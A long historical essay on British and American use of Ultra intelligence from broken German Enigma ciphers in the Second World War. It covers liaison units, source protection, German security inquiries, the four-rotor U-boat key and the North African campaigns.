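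The liaison units in France were the first of a network of Special Liaison Units. Frederick Winterbotham, who set them up, had been a pilot in the First World War and joined MI6 in 1929, according to Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021). By his own account, he thought of the scheme in April 1940, when GC&CS broke four short messages about German air force personnel and he began to wonder how to handle more decrypts. By the end of the war, about 40 units were serving commands around the world.

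A unit consisted of a few officers and sergeants, whose low ranks helped them avoid attention. They received Hut 3's signals by radio and deciphered them. A May 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States (quoted in Hilles) gave the officer in charge direct access to the commander-in-chief. A fairly junior officer could therefore advise a general on how to handle Ultra without going through the general's staff.

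The units used Typex machines at larger headquarters and one-time pads at army headquarters. A one-time pad is a set of sheets of random figures that the sender and receiver use once and then destroy. Pads are more secure than machines but much slower. The US Army study found that a station with a machine could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same staff, and could more easily correct errors caused by bad weather. The pad rule dated from North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters and captured a machine. It stayed in force in 1944 and 1945, when this was much less likely, so the headquarters that were usually closest to the fighting had the slower system. At times an army group headquarters with machines was farther forward than an army headquarters with pads.

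Other delays arose because some American armies at first shared a liaison unit with the air command that supported them. Once the two headquarters moved miles apart, an officer had to drive to the unit to collect the messages and could do so only once a day. A headquarters with its own unit typically received four deliveries a day and got signals marked with four or five Zs immediately.

Even at its best, the system was too slow for some purposes. Air commands needed a constant supply of current information about enemy operations and tactics. *Bletchley Park and the RAF Y Service*, a set of recollections, explains that Enigma decrypts did not meet this need. In the European theatre, the air force's own radio interception service and GC&CS's German air section together supplied the information.

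In March 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, arranged for each American field command that received Ultra to have a specially trained officer to evaluate and present it. About 28 men served in these posts in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and most of the rest were lawyers. They trained in Hut 3, and some also visited headquarters in the Mediterranean to see how commanders there used the material. The British had no equivalent officer and left Ultra to their regular intelligence staff.

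Deciding who could see Ultra was difficult. Several headquarters had cleared people by job title before the Ultra officer arrived, and he then found that others would have made better use of it. Ultra officers most often recommended clearing the chief target officer and the heads of the order of battle and signals intelligence sections, because they could combine Ultra with other information. Corps staffs, one level below an army, did not receive Ultra. The Ultra officer could help them by correcting mistakes in the army's ordinary intelligence summaries and by writing accurate estimates that did not reveal the source.

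### Winterbotham's memoir

Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* (1974) was the first book in English to describe the system, and it shaped popular ideas of how Ultra worked. He wrote it from memory, without official records, and admitted he understood little about codebreaking. He mistook the Japanese cipher machine PURPLE for a version of Enigma and confused Dillwyn Knox with someone else.

Winterbotham is most reliable on the units he ran. He describes a liaison officer who handed over a message, waited while the commander read it, and took it back to destroy it. The commander was often the only person at his headquarters who knew the source. The US Army study confirms that paper was strictly controlled, with Ultra officers signing for every message and afterwards destroying it or returning it to the unit. But American headquarters in 1944 and 1945 let more people read the messages. Several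 officers attended a daily briefing of 15 to 30 minutes and visited the Ultra office during the day to read messages in detail. Winterbotham's account may fit the early years better, when there were fewer signals and fewer people were cleared to see them.

The book is much weaker on what Ultra achieved. It credits Ultra with helping the British in the Battle of Britain, the air campaign of 1940. Hinsley, who worked from the official records, found no basis for such claims about the battle, the threat of invasion or the Blitz. Winterbotham also wrote that decrypts gave clear warning of the raid on Coventry in November 1940 and that, to protect the source, Churchill took no special measures. Calvocoressi replied that Ultra never mentioned Coventry and that Churchill expected the bombers to attack London.

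### How commanders learned to use Ultra

The army and air route faced its hardest test in North Africa in the summer of 1942. In the first week of June, GC&CS began to read the German army's keys there within about a day and also broke a new key that linked the German army and air force. Hinsley calls this new key the "most voluble and valuable" of the Enigma keys. On 11 July the authorities allowed staff in Cairo to decrypt its messages locally. GC&CS presumably still found the settings in England, where its bombes were, and sent them to Cairo, but the messages no longer had to travel to England and back before a commander in Egypt could read them.

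The authorities rarely made such exceptions, and this one was risky because the German commander Erwin Rommel's army was at El Alamein, about 150 miles from Cairo. They evidently thought the hours saved were worth the risk.

Hinsley found that the Middle East commands took some time to learn to use the better supply of decrypts well, too long to prevent the loss of the port of Tobruk on 21 June. By July they were using it well enough to help stop Rommel at El Alamein. So even a staff that had been receiving Ultra for more than a year needed several weeks to adjust when it became faster and fuller. The decrypts also made British field intelligence better at its other work.

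American headquarters went through a similar process in 1944. Some Ultra officers had to put on a "show" at the morning briefing to hold their generals' attention. At the US Ninth Army, the Ultra officer reported that estimates of the German garrison at Brest from other sources were 50% too low. A count of prisoners proved him right within a week, and according to the US Army study, Ultra always had a receptive audience there afterwards.

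These officers came to value Ultra mainly as a check on other intelligence. A headquarters received a mass of reports from prisoners, agents, patrols and photographs, and Ultra helped the staff pick out the correct ones. The officers also found it dangerous to rely on Ultra too much, and one warned against becoming isolated from other sources and believing that Ultra would provide all the intelligence they needed.

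In December 1944 the Germans surprised the Allies with an offensive in the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg. Hilles writes that the only clear warning of something like it had come from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported a talk that August in which Hitler said the attack would begin in November. Intelligence staff did not take the report very seriously. Shortly before the attack, the German units' radio traffic died down. The analysts who studied radio networks recognised that the units were at least relocating, but the intelligence staff above them did not alert the commands (SIGINT Historian, 2025).

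At other times the system worked quickly. In March 1945 the German commander in the west refused to give one of his army groups the entire output of two ammunition factories, explaining that the factories made all the medium field howitzer ammunition for the western front. The Allied air forces already knew where the factories were but had never attacked them, because nobody had realised their importance. The Ultra officer at the US Ninth Air Force took the decrypt of the commander's message to the director of operations, and within hours American aircraft had destroyed both factories.

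## How the source was protected and recovered after cipher changes

Any use of Ultra could reveal the source. For example, a German officer who noticed how suddenly American aircraft struck the two ammunition factories in March 1945 might have asked how the Americans knew the factories were important. The Allies therefore had to judge which operations were worth the risk. They also had to find a way to read a cipher again after the Germans changed it, whatever the reason for the change.

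### Gain now against loss later

Let G be the gain from an operation, p the added chance that it leads the enemy to shut the codebreakers out, and L the value of the intelligence they would lose before they got back in. The operation is worth doing if G is greater than p × L.

Suppose a decrypt reveals where a U-boat will meet the submarine that refuels it. In this example, with invented numbers, sinking the refuelling submarine would save 40,000 tons of Allied shipping. Reading the U-boats' key saves 100,000 tons a month, and a new cipher would keep the codebreakers out for ten months, so L is a million tons. The Allies can attack at once, or they can first send an aircraft for the Germans to see, but the aircraft would give some U-boats time to dive and escape.

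| | Expected gain (tons) | Chance of losing the source | Expected loss (tons) | Balance (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 40,000 | 10% | 100,000 | −60,000 |
| Send the aircraft first | 30,000 | 1% | 10,000 | +20,000 |

The answer depends heavily on how fast the codebreakers can recover. If they needed only one month, L would be 100,000 tons, and even the immediate attack would have a net gain of 30,000 tons. Small risks also add up. If each of fifty attacks carries an independent 1% risk of losing the source, the chance of losing it at some point is about 40%. The true figure could be higher, because an enemy who has seen forty suspicious attacks will look harder at the next one.

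A commander who wants to sink a ship sees the gain clearly, but if the attack exposed the source, the loss would fall mostly on other people. This is a good reason to set general rules rather than leave the decision to each headquarters.

### Rules and cover stories

The British protected Ultra first by letting few people read it, a limit that the Special Liaison Units enforced in the field. Early in the war, they also disguised decrypts as reports from Boniface, an invented spy who supposedly ran a network of agents in Germany. If a report leaked, the Germans would look for a traitor instead of changing their ciphers.

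The second rule was that nobody should act on Ultra unless the enemy could explain the action in some other way. Decrypts showed when supply ships would sail for North Africa, but before attacking, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" the ships and made sure the enemy saw it. Hinsley recounts that the Germans and Italians came to believe the Allies had some 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta. The Allies actually had 25 submarines there, and the force on Malta at times had as few as three aircraft. Commanders also sent two or three flights over empty sea so that the crews would not wonder why a single flight always found the convoy.

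Most people at Bletchley Park knew their own section's work and little about anyone else's. By the middle of the war, thousands of people in Britain and America knew that the Allies were reading important German messages. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's once-secret American study of the German inquiries, points out that only a handful knew which keys were being read, by what method and how quickly. The Germans did pick up some of the gossip. A captured Allied soldier in North Africa told them that the British and Americans were working together and shared a very large "park" of punched-card machines, presumably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. The Germans did not follow this up. They suspected that Enigma was being read but never suspected the same of Tunny, and Meyer thinks that whoever talked may have known about Enigma but not Tunny.

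### Where commanders stretched the rule, and what secrecy cost

The Allies most risked exposing Ultra when they attacked U-boats' meetings at sea. Refuelling submarines were valuable targets because each kept many other boats on patrol, and in 1943 the US Navy used Ultra to hunt them. Aircraft usually sighted the target first as cover, but not always. The Germans reviewed their meetings at sea and found that Allied forces had turned up at every one between 3 and 11 August 1943. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and the tanker Brake at a meeting in the Indian Ocean, again without adequate cover. Meyer writes that this caused a crisis over cipher security and led the German navy to introduce separate settings for each U-boat, which gave GC&CS serious trouble by the end of the war.

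The attacks may still have been worth it. They helped to defeat the U-boats in 1943, and the separate settings came into wide use only in late 1944, when losing the source would do the Allies less harm.

In another case, five ships left Naples for North Africa with urgent supplies, and the British had no time to arrange a sighting. Churchill approved the attack and all five ships sank. The British then sent a radio message congratulating a non-existent spy in Naples. According to some accounts, the Germans read the message and believed it.

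Secrecy could also keep a commander from seeing the best evidence for his orders. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, was not cleared for Ultra. In 1944 his superiors told him to bomb oil plants, partly because German messages revealed how badly the loss of fuel was hurting Germany. Harris received some of this information without being told its source, and he dismissed oil as a "panacea" that distracted him from bombing cities. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that not knowing the source affected his attitude, though Harris was deeply committed to area bombing and might have resisted anyway.

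Compartmentalization also kept people from combining useful information. In March 1943 Lieutenant McMahan, a US Navy codebreaker, suspected from a German order that the Germans had read a message diverting a convoy. He had to persuade the Navy's convoy office to show him its messages before he could confirm this, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

### What the Germans found out

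Within weeks of invading Poland, the German army had evidence against Enigma's security. Captured Polish papers included decrypts of German messages and records of unusually large salaries for two mathematics students. Army cryptographers reviewed their procedures and correctly identified the doubled message key as a weakness. They reasoned that the Poles could have exploited it only with a special machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that Poland had managed anything so ambitious, though the Polish bomb was such a machine. The Germans stopped worrying after they tightened the procedure in 1940.

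Later in the war, two Polish officers in a prison camp near Hamburg confirmed that their bureau had read the army's Enigma for several years before 1939. They had been too senior to know the method. A colleague recalled that the German who questioned them "did not bother to get details", and the German cryptographers concluded that the problem was in the past.

In June 1941 the British used Ultra to sink much of the fleet that supplied German warships at sea. They sank so many ships that they risked exposing the source, but the German navy's own inquiries put the losses down to spies and chance, according to *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II* (Russell, 1980).

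Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had stronger evidence in early 1943. For two and a half weeks in January his boats found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. In February, apart from chance sightings, they met convoys only at the ends of their patrol lines, as if the ships were steering around them. The German naval codebreakers, B-Dienst, were also reading Allied estimates of U-boat positions. One report in April placed twenty boats in an area where Dönitz had eighteen. Another, which Dönitz called "disquieting" in his war diary, placed five near a refuelling point where no boat had used its radio for several days. Direction-finding could not account for that second report, because it locates a boat only when the boat transmits.

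Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications intelligence, investigated and cleared Enigma, as he had in 1941. He gave several reasons:

- The Allied reports themselves attributed the positions to direction-finding.
- Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port and which way they were heading.
- Allied information about two groups of U-boats was vague, and he thought codebreakers would have had exact positions.

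The first reason was weak, since a cover story would have looked the same. The third was even weaker, because U-boats disguised the map references in their messages. Until the Allies captured the key to the disguise in June 1944, they could read a whole message and still be unsure of a position. Delays in decryption also made positions vaguer.

Maertens also had some luck when a British bomber came down at Rotterdam on 2 February 1943 carrying a new type of radar with a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres. Older sets used about 1.5 metres, and the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect the new one. The Germans now had a real device that could find a surfaced submarine without its crew knowing. Dönitz decided that airborne radar explained everything except "two or three doubtful cases".

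In August 1943 German military intelligence forwarded a report from an agent in the US Navy Department, whom it considered its best source in Washington. He said the Allies were reading the orders to U-boats. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) notes that little action followed. The naval command left the question open and went on blaming radar and treason.

### Why they cleared the cipher

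The historian Ratcliff looks for the answer in flaws in Germany's organisation, and several pieces of evidence support her. The army's Captain Kempe kept the Polish papers and would not show them to Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptographer at the armed forces high command, because the two men were on bad terms. After the war, Fenner still doubted that the Poles had succeeded. The high command never heard about the agent in Washington, and the navy apparently knew nothing of the Polish affair, although naval officers had attended some of the interrogations. So no single office had all of the Polish decrypts, the agent's warning and the record of the U-boat meetings.

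*Search for Security*, a study of the surviving naval inquiries, finds that the investigators also used flawed methods and would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs that their ciphers had been broken. They found it easier to credit the Allies with better radar than with better codebreakers.

Large numbers probably misled the Germans too, as the title of Ratcliff's *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) suggests. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy report, counts about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways to encipher a message on the four-rotor naval machine. That is how many settings an enemy would face if it tried every one, which the bombe avoided doing.

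The same US Navy report blames a German national trait of "boundless blind and arrogant conceit". This is a poor explanation, because the British Admiralty was just as confident in its own convoy cipher while B-Dienst was reading it.

Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, even though their senior cryptographers insisted after the war that it was unbreakable. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50% secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. The navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but attributed this to captured or betrayed keys. On this view, the Germans were wrong more about how the Allies were reading Enigma than about whether they were, and German informants could not correct the mistake because none of the informants knew how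 to break the machine.

The Germans could have worked out the method themselves. In 1944 the navy asked a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break a key. The navy decorated him and ordered changes to the rotors, but too late to matter. Germany had the necessary talent, which favours Ratcliff's explanation that, for most of the war, nobody in authority assigned a suitable person to investigate how Enigma could be broken.

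Meyer concludes that Ultra's survival does not prove that the Allied security rules were effective. In the comparison above, p combines the chance that the enemy becomes suspicious with the chance that he then makes a change that works. The Germans were often suspicious, but their changes usually failed.

### The fourth rotor

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a new Enigma machine, the M4, with their own key, which the Germans called Triton and GC&CS called Shark. The M4 had a fourth rotor, Beta, next to a thinner reflector. An operator could set Beta to any of 26 positions, but it did not turn while he typed.

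Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* explains why the four-rotor naval Enigma was less than a true four-rotor machine. Its fourth rotor, Beta, could not change places with the other eight, so the number of rotor orders stayed at 336. Had all nine been interchangeable, there would have been 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024. Beta stood still next to the reflector, so the two together acted as a single reflector with 26 possible wirings. Codebreakers had to test every old setting with each wiring, which made the search 26 times longer. A three-rotor bombe that had needed about 17 hours to run a crib through 60 rotor orders would now need 442 hours, or more than 18 days.

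The fourth rotor also ruled out Banburismus. Two messages were now worth comparing only if this rotor had been in the same position for both, so Hut 8 would have needed about 7,800 messages a day instead of 300, and the U-boats never sent that many.

Hut 8 already knew the new wiring. With Beta in its neutral position, the M4 behaved exactly like the old machine, so that U-boats could still communicate with stations that had only three rotors. This compatibility had helped the codebreakers reconstruct Beta and the new reflector in December 1941, before they had captured either.

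The codebreakers lacked cribs. They had been getting many from the U-boats' weather reports, which the crews shortened with a code book before enciphering them. The Germans introduced a new edition of the book on 20 January 1942, twelve days before Shark began. Hut 8 now faced a longer search and had no cribs to run on the bombes. It read almost nothing on Shark for ten and a half months, a period of heavy shipping losses.

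### U-559 and the weather reports

On 30 October 1942 British ships forced the submarine U-559 to the surface near Port Said in Egypt. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, recovered the new weather code book and a second book that U-boats used for short reports of convoys. The submarine then sank suddenly, drowning Fasson and Grazier, who had apparently gone back for the Enigma machine. Erskine notes that Hut 8 did not need the machine, but an Admiralty order still required crews to make every effort to capture one.

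The books took until 24 November to reach Hut 8, for reasons nobody has explained. With them, the codebreakers could work out what a U-boat had typed into its Enigma:

1. The U-boat observed the weather, turned it into a few letters with the code book, enciphered them and sent them by radio.
2. A German shore station deciphered the report and passed it to the weather service, which combined it with others and broadcast the result in a separate weather cipher.
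3. Hut 10, Bletchley Park's weather section, had been reading that cipher since February 1941, so it knew what weather the Germans had recorded in each area.
4. Direction-finding showed roughly where the U-boat was, and hence which weather it had reported.
5. Hut 8 looked up that weather in the captured book, which gave the letters the U-boat had enciphered.

Sale constructed an example:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
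|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted signal | K | Q | J | M | U | A | U | J | S | Z | L |
| Letters from the code book | Z | Y | R | Q | S | O | V | K | V | Q | M |

The fifth column links S to U, the seventh links U to V and the ninth links V back to S, so this crib contains a loop that a bombe could test. But it has only eleven letters, and Sale tried more than 50 rotor positions before he got one this good. Even so, it produced about ten stops per rotor order, while GC&CS preferred no more than four. In real use, the U-boat's position might also be wrong, or the German operator might have mixed up the code letters.

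After hundreds of bombe runs, Hut 8 discovered that U-boats sent their weather reports with Beta, the M4's fourth rotor, in neutral. The weather stations had only three-rotor machines, so the crews had to make the M4 work like one. A run therefore took 17 hours instead of 442. Each successful run also gave Hut 8 the day's rotor order and plugboard settings for the U-boats' other messages, leaving mainly Beta's position to find.

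On 13 December 1942 GC&CS sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats. The recovery had taken 44 days from the capture of the books, including the 25 days the books spent in transit.

Hut 8 nearly lost access to Shark, the U-boat cipher, on 10 March 1943, when the Germans replaced the weather book again. It warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read Shark for months, but it was reading it again within nine days. It now used the second book from U-559 to guess the contents of short convoy sightings, which were only 22 characters long and were also sent in three-rotor form. By the end of June, Hut 8 had broken Shark for 90 of 112 days, though some solutions came a week or more late. British four-rotor bombes entered service in June and American ones in August, and from September Hut 8 generally broke Shark within 24 hours.

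Erskine believes that without the books from U-559, Hut 8 could not have broken Shark before the four-rotor bombes arrived, and perhaps not even then. It would have gone at least six more months without reading the U-boats' messages.

### Why German improvements fell short

The Germans improved Enigma repeatedly, but each time they left enough of the old system in place for the codebreakers to use:

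| Improvement | What the Germans left in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth rotor, February 1942 | Short signals still used three rotors | The search for their settings was 26 times shorter |
| New weather book, March 1943 | The book for convoy sightings stayed in use | Hut 8 was back within nine days |
| A second fourth rotor and reflector, July 1943 | Each combination lasted a whole month | The codebreakers usually had to identify it only once a month |
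| Reflector with changeable wiring | The air force used it wrongly; the army used it correctly on only one key; the navy never adopted it | Most keys kept a fixed reflector |
| Rings with adjustable notches | Officials put off the decision in 1943 because they thought Enigma secure | The first 12,000 were nearly finished when the war ended |

The last two could have done serious damage. The codebreakers had to know the reflector's wiring to use the bombe, which worked best when the middle rotor stayed still throughout the crib. With adjustable notches, the Germans could have made the rotors move often and unpredictably. The US Navy report from Crypto Cellar Research describes an even simpler change. Single plugboard wires that changed A to N without changing N to A would have defeated Welchman's diagonal board and been just as easy to make as the cables in use.

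Some half-measures had good practical reasons. The German navy could not give every ship and weather station a new machine on the same day, so the M4 had to be compatible with the old one. Britain was also slow. It had designed a better system for its own naval codes by 1941 but did not finish distributing it to the Royal Navy until mid-1943.

The Germans also directed most of their precautions at the wrong danger. The navy's Enigma regulations covered theft and capture at length but made no allowance for codebreaking. It printed key lists in soluble ink and introduced code words, known only to an officer on each boat, that altered the settings if the enemy captured the list. But the clerks who wrote the lists followed a regular pattern to avoid repeating rotors, which roughly halved the codebreakers' work in finding the rotor order. Changing the keys protected against theft, but the codebreakers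 could attack the new keys in the same way as the old ones.

GC&CS usually recovered after cipher changes, but it had little success against the separate keys that the German navy introduced for each U-boat. The navy introduced them partly to guard against betrayal, but they also left the codebreakers with very few messages on any one key and a separate search for every boat. By February 1945 nearly all the U-boat command's operational messages used these keys, and GC&CS had solved only three of the keys, for brief periods. It was confident that it could break more with many extra staff and bombes, but Germany surrendered before it had to try.

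## How long each break took to affect the fighting in the Mediterranean and Europe

The Germans never permanently stopped GC&CS from reading Enigma, so Britain had several years to learn how to use the decrypts. GC&CS broke its first wartime key in January 1940, fourteen months before Ultra first helped win a battle. By the summer of 1942, a newly broken key could affect the fighting within about a month.

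### Delays by key

The delay in the table is the time between first reading a key and the first operation whose outcome reading it changed. Most of the dates and judgments are Hinsley's. The date for the air force key comes from *The History of Hut 6*, and the dates for the army keys in Africa come from *Bletchley Park vs Berlin* (2011), a blog article that draws on the British official history and on figures from Ralph Erskine.

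| Key or cipher | First read | Read currently | First clear effect | Delay | What else the Allies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air force's main key | May 1940 | Regularly from May 1940, with varying delays | Matapan, March 1941 | 10 months | Secure channels to commanders; a fleet within reach |
| Naval Enigma, home waters | 1940, old messages only | June 1941 | Fewer ships lost to U-boats, July 1941 | At least 8 months | Convoys that could change course |
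| Italian shipping cipher | End of June 1941 | End of June 1941 | Sinkings before the Crusader offensive, November 1941 | Under 5 months | Ships and aircraft on Malta |
| German army keys in Africa | September 1941 | Not at this stage | Crusader, November 1941 | 2 months | An army ready to attack |
| One of the same keys, after a four-month loss | April 1942 | June 1942 | El Alamein, July 1942 | 3 months | A position that Rommel could not outflank |
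| German army–air force liaison key | June 1942 | June 1942 | El Alamein, July 1942 | 1 month | Staff in Cairo to decrypt it |
| U-boats' four-rotor key | December 1942 | December 1942 | Convoys avoid the U-boats, January 1943 | 1 month | Convoys that could change course |
| Tunny link from Berlin to Rundstedt | March 1944 | March 1944, until about the landings | New plans for Utah beach, May 1944 | 2 months | Time to change the plans |

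These delays are approximate because commanders usually had decrypts from several keys at once, so crediting an operation to one of them involves some guesswork. The table leaves out keys that never had a clear effect. Hinsley, reviewing a book by Ralph Bennett in the London Review of Books, notes that Britain had a steady supply of Ultra about the German occupation of Yugoslavia but no command there that could use it.

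Even so, the delays became shorter. The air force key took ten months to affect the fighting partly because Britain still had to set up secure channels and teach commanders how to use Ultra, and later keys benefited from that work. Bennett thinks the Allies had finished learning to use Ultra by the summer of 1942, which was also when they had enough troops and equipment to act on it. Because both happened at about the same time, it is hard to tell which did more to shorten the delays.

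### The Battle of Britain

The ten-month figure for the air force key assumes Hinsley is right that Ultra played no role in the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940. If he is wrong, the delay was only about three months.

Winterbotham claimed that Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, used Ultra to make decisions and lost his job because he could not tell his critics about it. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, took the claim seriously. He wrote that Ultra often gave the targets and routes of raids before or at the same time as radar, and sometimes showed which formations were decoys. But he called any assessment tentative until the documents were available, and he cited another historian, Telford Taylor, who considered Ultra's role "negligible".

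Hinsley's view seems better supported by the documents than Winterbotham's, at least for decisions during the battle. According to the history website Ghost Bombers, Churchill received a list on 15 October 1940 of Air Ministry personnel who knew the secret, and it did not include Dowding or the heads of Bomber Command and Coastal Command. This is not quite proof, because the list might not have covered everyone outside the ministry. But Ghost Bombers also reports, from a reading of the decrypts, that they rarely revealed a major air operation beforehand, though they contained clues that analysts could combine with other traffic.

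### Matapan and Rommel's disobedience

At the end of March 1941, the British Mediterranean fleet defeated the Italian navy off Cape Matapan in Greece. Hinsley says that a few German and Italian decrypts made the victory possible because they arrived in time. The fleet needed relatively little information from them, since an admiral with strong enough ships within reach may only need to know when the enemy will be at sea.

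Ultra was less helpful on land. General Erwin Rommel had just arrived in Libya with German troops to support the Italians. Deutsch recounts that General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, knew from Ultra that Rommel had orders to wait until May before attacking. Rommel ignored them, attacked in March and reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April. For a time the British wondered whether the Germans knew about Ultra and were using it to deceive them.

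GC&CS had read the orders correctly, but its Enigma decrypts still came only from air force keys, so it was not yet reading the German army's own messages in Africa. By June it could not read any of the Italian armed services' ciphers either. Wavell tried to drive Rommel back in May and again in June, and Ultra did nothing to prevent either attempt from failing. It was more useful in Greece in April, where German air force reports showed how far the German army had advanced and helped the British force retreat in good order.

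### Crete

In May 1941 Germany invaded Crete from the air. General Bernard Freyberg had about 42,000 men to defend the island against 22,000 attackers, and Ultra had given him an outline of the German plan. The historian Antony Beevor wrote that "few commanders in history had enjoyed such precise intelligence".

*The Battle of Crete 1941*, a paper subtitled "The Poverty of Ultra", compares the messages with what happened and finds them much less precise. The most detailed was a summary sent to Crete on 13 May:

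| | Summary of 13 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Preparations complete by 17 May; no date for the attack | The attack began on 20 May |
| First landings | Paratroops, with gliders probably coming later | Gliders, then paratroops |
| Places | Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, all on the first day | Maleme and nearby areas in the morning, the other two in the afternoon |
| Paratroops | About 12,000 | 9,530 on the first day, including troops in gliders |
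| Troops coming by sea | 10,000, with about twelve transport ships | Two flotillas of small vessels, each able to carry one battalion |

The paper also found that several messages with more detail about the plan apparently never went to Crete. Some of the information that did reach Freyberg came from British estimates rather than decrypted German text.

But the summary was right on the most important point, that the Germans would use airborne troops to seize the airfields. Freyberg's son and biographer says it made the general realise that his troops along the beaches were in the wrong place to meet such an attack. The inflated forecast of troops arriving by sea can only have made it harder for him to move his men.

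The Germans won because they captured the airfield at Maleme. New Zealand troops held a hill vital to its defence, but they withdrew because they wrongly believed they were too weak to withstand another attack. The Germans then landed reinforcements at Maleme on 21 and 22 May. Ultra could not have prevented the withdrawal, because the New Zealanders were wrong about the state of their own units. They needed better battlefield communications, and the Allies also needed aircraft, since Germany controlled the air.

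Hinsley thinks the warning still made the German victory extremely costly. This seems plausible because the defenders knew roughly where the paratroops would land, but the paper raises the question of whether they would have fought any differently without Ultra.

### The Italian shipping cipher and Crusader

At the end of June 1941 GC&CS broke a machine cipher that the Italians had been using since late 1940 for messages about their Mediterranean shipping. From then on it read these messages with little delay. The number of decrypts rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942.

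Rommel depended on supplies that came by sea, and the British learned from the decrypts when the ships would sail. Malta lay close to the routes, so British ships and aircraft based there could attack quickly. Before and during Operation Crusader, the British offensive that opened on 18 November, the share of Axis supply ships that the British sank rose from 20% to 50%. Hinsley concludes that the sinkings prevented Rommel from resuming his advance before the offensive began.

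GC&CS had also begun to read Chaffinch, a group of three keys that Rommel's army used for general traffic, messages to higher authorities and administration. Using captured material, it read these keys from 17 September to 19 October and again from 2 November to 6 December, often a week or more late. During Crusader the British captured settings for Phoenix, the key used for messages between Rommel's army headquarters and its corps and divisions, and read it until 23 November. For the first time the Eighth Army had Ultra about the condition and movements of Rommel's forces. By the end of the year the Eighth Army had driven him back to El Agheila, in western Cyrenaica.

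The success did not last, partly because the Germans responded to their losses at sea by sending more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. The aircraft bombed Malta heavily. On 18 December the island's small force of cruisers and destroyers ran into a minefield, which sank two of the four ships and badly damaged the others. *Bletchley Park vs Berlin* points out that the Italians moved supplies almost undisturbed during the first half of 1942, even though the British still knew their routes and schedules.

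The change between autumn 1941 and early 1942 is unusually good evidence of how much the value of codebreaking depended on having forces to act on it. GC&CS was still reading the same cipher in early 1942, and in greater volume, but the British had lost the means to attack most of the ships. The Germans had largely cancelled the value of the break without changing the cipher or even suspecting that it was being read.

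### The leak from Cairo

GC&CS lost the army keys in the same months that the Germans gained an excellent source of their own. In the autumn of 1941 an Italian intelligence unit opened the American military attaché's safe in Rome, photographed a code book and put it back. Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American attaché in Cairo, used the same code to report to Washington on the British army. By January 1942 Italy had shared the code with Germany. According to HistoryNet, the leak lasted six months and 11 days, and its information reached Rommel even faster than Ultra reached the British.

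New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* describes how Bletchley Park discovered the leak. Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old who had started there as a clerk, searched decrypts for signs that the enemy was reading Allied messages. On 24 April Bletchley Park decrypted a German air force message that cited a "particularly reliable source" as saying the British could not attack in Libya before June. Other messages gave the positions of British units and named divisions that were unfit for combat. Storey thought the source was probably an agent.

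On 10 June GC&CS read a report whose source judged British training poor "according to American ideas", a comparison only an American was likely to make. The British warned Washington that someone was reading an American code, but William Friedman, the chief American codebreaker, replied that the suspect code was no longer in use. Edward Travis then sent him a German message that revealed British plans to raid nine airfields on the night of 12 June. GC&CS had decrypted the message too late to warn the raiders, and the raids failed.

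The Americans confirmed the leak by 16 June. The next day the War Department ordered Fellers to change his code, but the commercial telegraph company failed to send the message. Tobruk fell on 20 June, and Fellers then reported that this was a good time for Rommel to take the Nile Delta. Rommel read the gist of this report and advanced into Egypt on 23 June. The leak stopped only on 24 or 25 June, two months after the first suspicious decrypt.

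The Germans also read a high-grade British army cipher in the region from the summer of 1941 to January 1942, and Captain Seebohm's radio intelligence unit listened to British commanders talking on the battlefield until Australian troops overran it on 10 July 1942. *Bletchley Park vs Berlin* quotes the historian Ferris's view that Britain "arguably lost the signals intelligence war" in this theatre between January 1941 and May 1942. But a reader's comment under the article points out that German intelligence failed to foresee Crusader. Like the British, the Germans could read many messages and still miss an important one or misjudge what it meant.

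### Gazala and El Alamein, 1942

In May 1942 the two armies faced each other at Gazala, west of Tobruk. The Germans had learned from Fellers that the British would not attack before June. GC&CS had recovered Chaffinch on 10 April, and decrypts from it and from air force keys gave the British a month's notice that Rommel would attack towards the end of May.

The British had a month's warning of the date of Rommel's attack, but Ultra did not reveal where he would attack. GC&CS was reading only about half of the Chaffinch traffic, at least a week late, and found nothing about his plan or the troop movements that might have revealed it. On 27 May his tanks drove around the southern end of the British minefields and attacked from behind. The British went on to suffer a severe defeat.

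By early July Rommel was at El Alamein, 60 miles from Alexandria. General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, had taken personal command of the Eighth Army and pulled most of it back to a line between the sea and the Qattara Depression. Tanks could not cross this lowland, so Rommel could not drive around the line as he had at Gazala. He attacked on 1 July and ran into an Indian brigade and a South African division that he did not know were there. Auchinleck, meanwhile, was receiving details of Rommel's battle plans and reports that the German armour was desperately short of fuel and ammunition, and his line held.

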